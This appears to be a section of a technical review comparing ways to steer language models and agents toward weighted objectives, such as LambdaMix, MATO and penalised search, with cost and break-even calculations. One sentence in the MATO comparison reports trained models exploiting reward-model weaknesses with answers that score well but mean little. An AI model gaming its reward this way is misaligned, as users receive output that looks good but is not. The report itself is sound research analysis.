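Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the weights into the network in place of the prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one adapter for each objective and adds the adapters to the base model in the proportions the user asks for. With two objectives, a layer's weights become

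W = W₀ + k(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

where W₀ is the fixed base layer, D₁ and D₂ are the changes that the two adapters make, w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights, and k is a constant. During training, the same w₁ and w₂ also weight the two rewards, so each mixture of adapters learns to serve the balance it stands for.

One test used school mathematics problems with added instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B rose from 47.0% to 95.3%, while its compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. Karouzos and Aletras tried eleven settings. Accuracy never fell when its weight rose, and no setting was worse than another on both measures. The training budget was also modest:

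| Approach | Training runs | Answers generated in training | Preferences available afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | any |
| Blending two specialised models | 2 | 64,000 | any |
| Five specialised models | 5 | 160,000 | 5 |

A model follows the weights only if it was trained with them. When training varied both the adapter mixture and the reward weights, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy ranged over 28.7 percentage points across the eleven settings. The range was 5.0 points when training varied only the mixture and 1.7 points when it varied only the reward weights.

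Two studies reached different conclusions about giving a model the objective weights in its prompt. In Karouzos and Aletras's test of helpfulness against harmlessness, the prompted model hardly responded to the weights. Its average helpfulness score on Qwen3.5-9B varied by 0.30, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. Lee and colleagues report that a single prompted model matched or beat methods that keep several models. They attribute poor results to the weights used in training. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the trade-off curve for humour and helpfulness. Training on weights near the extremes restored the curve. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting its training towards the weights on which the current model performs worst. It took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative they tested. The two papers used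 different objectives and training procedures, so the choice of training weights may explain only part of the disagreement.

A weight of this kind controls the average over many prompts but can have the wrong effect on a single one. Karouzos and Aletras show three answers to a question about manipulative marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8. This is a serious limit for an agent that makes one purchase, because there is no second candidate to check it against.

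Apart from the fisherman, all of this evidence comes from written answers. To extend the method to shopping, each training task would state a randomly drawn penalty per click, λ, and the reward would be the task reward minus λ times the number of clicks. If this worked, the user could set λ in the prompt and the agent would need only one attempt. We don't yet know whether agents would follow such a number over a long series of actions. Prompted agents make too many tool calls, which shows that they don't do so reliably without training.

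Many commercial models already have a similar but coarser control, an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high that makes the model reason less or more before it acts. The developer decides what the levels mean and the user picks one. The setting mainly affects how many tokens the agent uses, so a user can't use it to tell the agent to prefer cheaper shoes. It may not reduce clicks either, since an agent that thinks less may open more wrong pages. It could still help within a search, because generating some attempts at low effort and some at high effort would give a wider range to choose from when applying the penalty.

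### How trained and untrained steering trade off

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares trade-off curves from both approaches on written answers. Its method, also called MATO, needs neither training nor a separate reward model. The user describes each preference in words. MATO then scores every possible next token by the logarithm of a ratio: the token's probability with the preference in the prompt, divided by its probability without it. A token that becomes much more likely when the prompt asks for humour therefore gets a high score for humour.

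MATO also adjusts the user's weights as it writes. If R_k is the total score so far for preference k, the new weight is proportional to

(the user's weight for k) × e^(−R_k/τ)

where τ limits how far the weights can move. Suppose a user gives two preferences equal weight and, at τ = 1, the answer so far has scored 2 on the first and 1 on the second. The weights become 27% and 73%, so the next tokens favour the neglected preference. An agent could use the same idea to track two costs during a long task, although MATO's experiments don't cover this.

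The comparison varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in six steps, with Qwen3-8B as the base model. The three trained methods gave smooth, evenly spaced curves, so changing the weight had a predictable effect. Their scores were generally lower than those of the untrained methods, which Luo and colleagues put down to differences between the training and test data. The trained models were also more prone to exploit weaknesses in the reward model with answers that scored well but meant little. Training on a flawed reward therefore makes the failures of search part of the agent, where lowering N can't remove them.

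Simply stating the weights in the prompt gave high scores, but the results bunched together and barely moved with the weights. MATO combined high scores with a good spread. It took the longest to write each token:

| Method | What it trains | Training time (hours) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | a model for each set of weights | 143.8 | 0.05 |
| MOD | a model for each objective | 131.4 | 0.12 |
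| RiC | one model that reads the weights | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| OPAD | nothing | 0 | 0.10 |
| MATO | nothing | 0 | 0.16 |

RiC generates each token 0.11 seconds faster than MATO. If an hour of training counts the same as an hour of generation, RiC makes up for its 3.4 hours of training after about 111,000 tokens, or 220 answers of 500 tokens each. MORLHF takes 4.7 million tokens, or about 9,400 answers, to make up for its training. This comparison ignores differences in quality, but on time alone, the case for training depends greatly on the training method.

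A second test suggests trying a prompt before steering or training. Luo and colleagues gave each question four preferences and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer met all of them. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 43% of questions with no mention of the preferences, 70% with the preferences in the prompt, and 75% with MATO. The prompt achieved most of the improvement and took almost no extra computation. Telling the model which preferences matter seems to work better than telling it how much each one matters.

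### Combining training with search

Search can still help an agent that has already been trained. *AgentRM*, which compared ways of scoring trajectories, also applied its reward model to a fine-tuned agent. On three tasks that the agent had trained for, the combination scored 11.4 points more than the best specialised agent. The two agents differ, so this margin includes any effect of the fine-tuning. Across nine tasks, search with an agent that had not been fine-tuned scored an average of 4.0 points more than the best general-purpose agent. None of these searches subtracted a penalty from the reward.

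Training should also help when a penalty is used, because it can make good attempts more common. If 5% of attempts are good, a search needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of including a good one. If fine-tuning raises the share to 50%, it needs only five. The penalty then adjusts which of the trained agent's attempts is chosen for each user.

Training can also make an agent's attempts too similar for a new reward target to make much difference. Putta and colleagues' trained agent rarely looked beyond the first page of WebShop results, so there would be few alternative products for a price penalty to rank. Counting the different products or routes in ten of the fine-tuned agent's attempts would help show whether this is a problem before combining training with a new reward target.

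A developer can also generate training data by running a penalised search on many practice tasks, then fine-tune the agent to imitate the winning trajectories. The agent learns to produce in one attempt what previously took ten. Yu and colleagues trained a GPT model on the results of their tree search in a similar way, without a penalty on cost. The agent also learns from the reward model's mistakes, so the developer should remove winning trajectories with a low task reward before training. The preference stays fixed at the weight used in the search, unless the developer trains on several weights and tells the agent which one applied.

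### When training pays for itself

The financial comparison is between one large payment and many small ones. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $0.05. A search with ten attempts costs $0.50 per task, while a trained agent makes one attempt for $0.05. Training therefore saves $0.45 per task. If it costs $5,000, it pays for itself after

$5,000 ÷ $0.45 ≈ 11,100 tasks

These prices are invented, but the formula works for any others. The extra fixed cost of training, divided by the amount training saves on each task, gives the number of tasks needed to recover that cost. That number is sensitive to the assumptions.

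| Change to the example | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 | 11,100 |
| The search first needs a $500 reward model | $0.45 | 10,000 |
| The search finds purchases worth $0.20 more to the user | $0.25 | 20,000 |
| The search needs only five attempts | $0.20 | 25,000 |
| The preference changes once and the agent has to train again | $0.45 | 22,200 |
| Good attempts are rare, so the search needs 59 and the trained agent 5 | $2.70 | 1,850 |

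The third row matters because search often improves task reward as well as reducing clicks or price. If the better purchases from search were worth more than $0.45 per task, training would not pay for itself at any number of tasks.

The last row is the strongest case for training. Search takes a lot of compute when the base agent seldom does what the user wants, so training helps most then. If the agent already behaves well in half of its attempts, a small search takes little compute and training saves little of it.

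At 100 purchases a day, 11,100 tasks take 111 days, and if the developer switches to a newer base model during that time, the training has to start again. A reward model lasts longer (Chen and colleagues used theirs with four different agents), but it may need checking on the new agent's trajectories. Similarly, an agent trained when a tool cost ten cents may use it too freely when the price doubles, whereas with search the developer only has to update the price in the cost term.

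This calculation leaves out waiting time and the real emails or paid calls that a search on a live website may involve. Reinforcement learning usually explores far more than a search does, but it can do so in a simulator before the agent is used on a real shop. If a simulator exists and the real actions can't be undone, training may be worthwhile long before it saves money. Without a simulator, both approaches take real actions while exploring, and a training run does so on far more tasks than a single search.

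### Choosing an approach

The calculations and experiments favour different choices in different circumstances, but trying a prompt first makes sense in all of them.

| Situation | Suggested choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider doesn't allow fine-tuning | Penalised search | It needs only the text of the attempts |
| Preferences differ between requests and tasks are few | Penalised search | Each new weight costs nothing to apply |
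| One lasting preference covers tens of thousands of tasks | Penalty in training | A single attempt per task repays the training |
| Many users have different preferences and tasks are numerous | Model trained to follow adjustable weights | One training run serves everyone, though the evidence comes mainly from written answers |
| The base agent almost never behaves as the user wants | Training, then a small search if needed | Search can't select a behaviour that never appears |
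| Real actions can't be undone but a simulator exists | Training, or a search run entirely in the simulator | The exploration happens where mistakes do no harm |
| A fine-tuned agent exists and its attempts still vary | Penalised search on top | The penalty adjusts each choice without new training |
| Every run must stay within a fixed limit | Hard budget enforced by the program | Neither a trained preference nor a penalty guarantees a limit |
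| The right weight is still unknown | Penalised search on saved attempts, then perhaps training | One set of attempts can test every weight |
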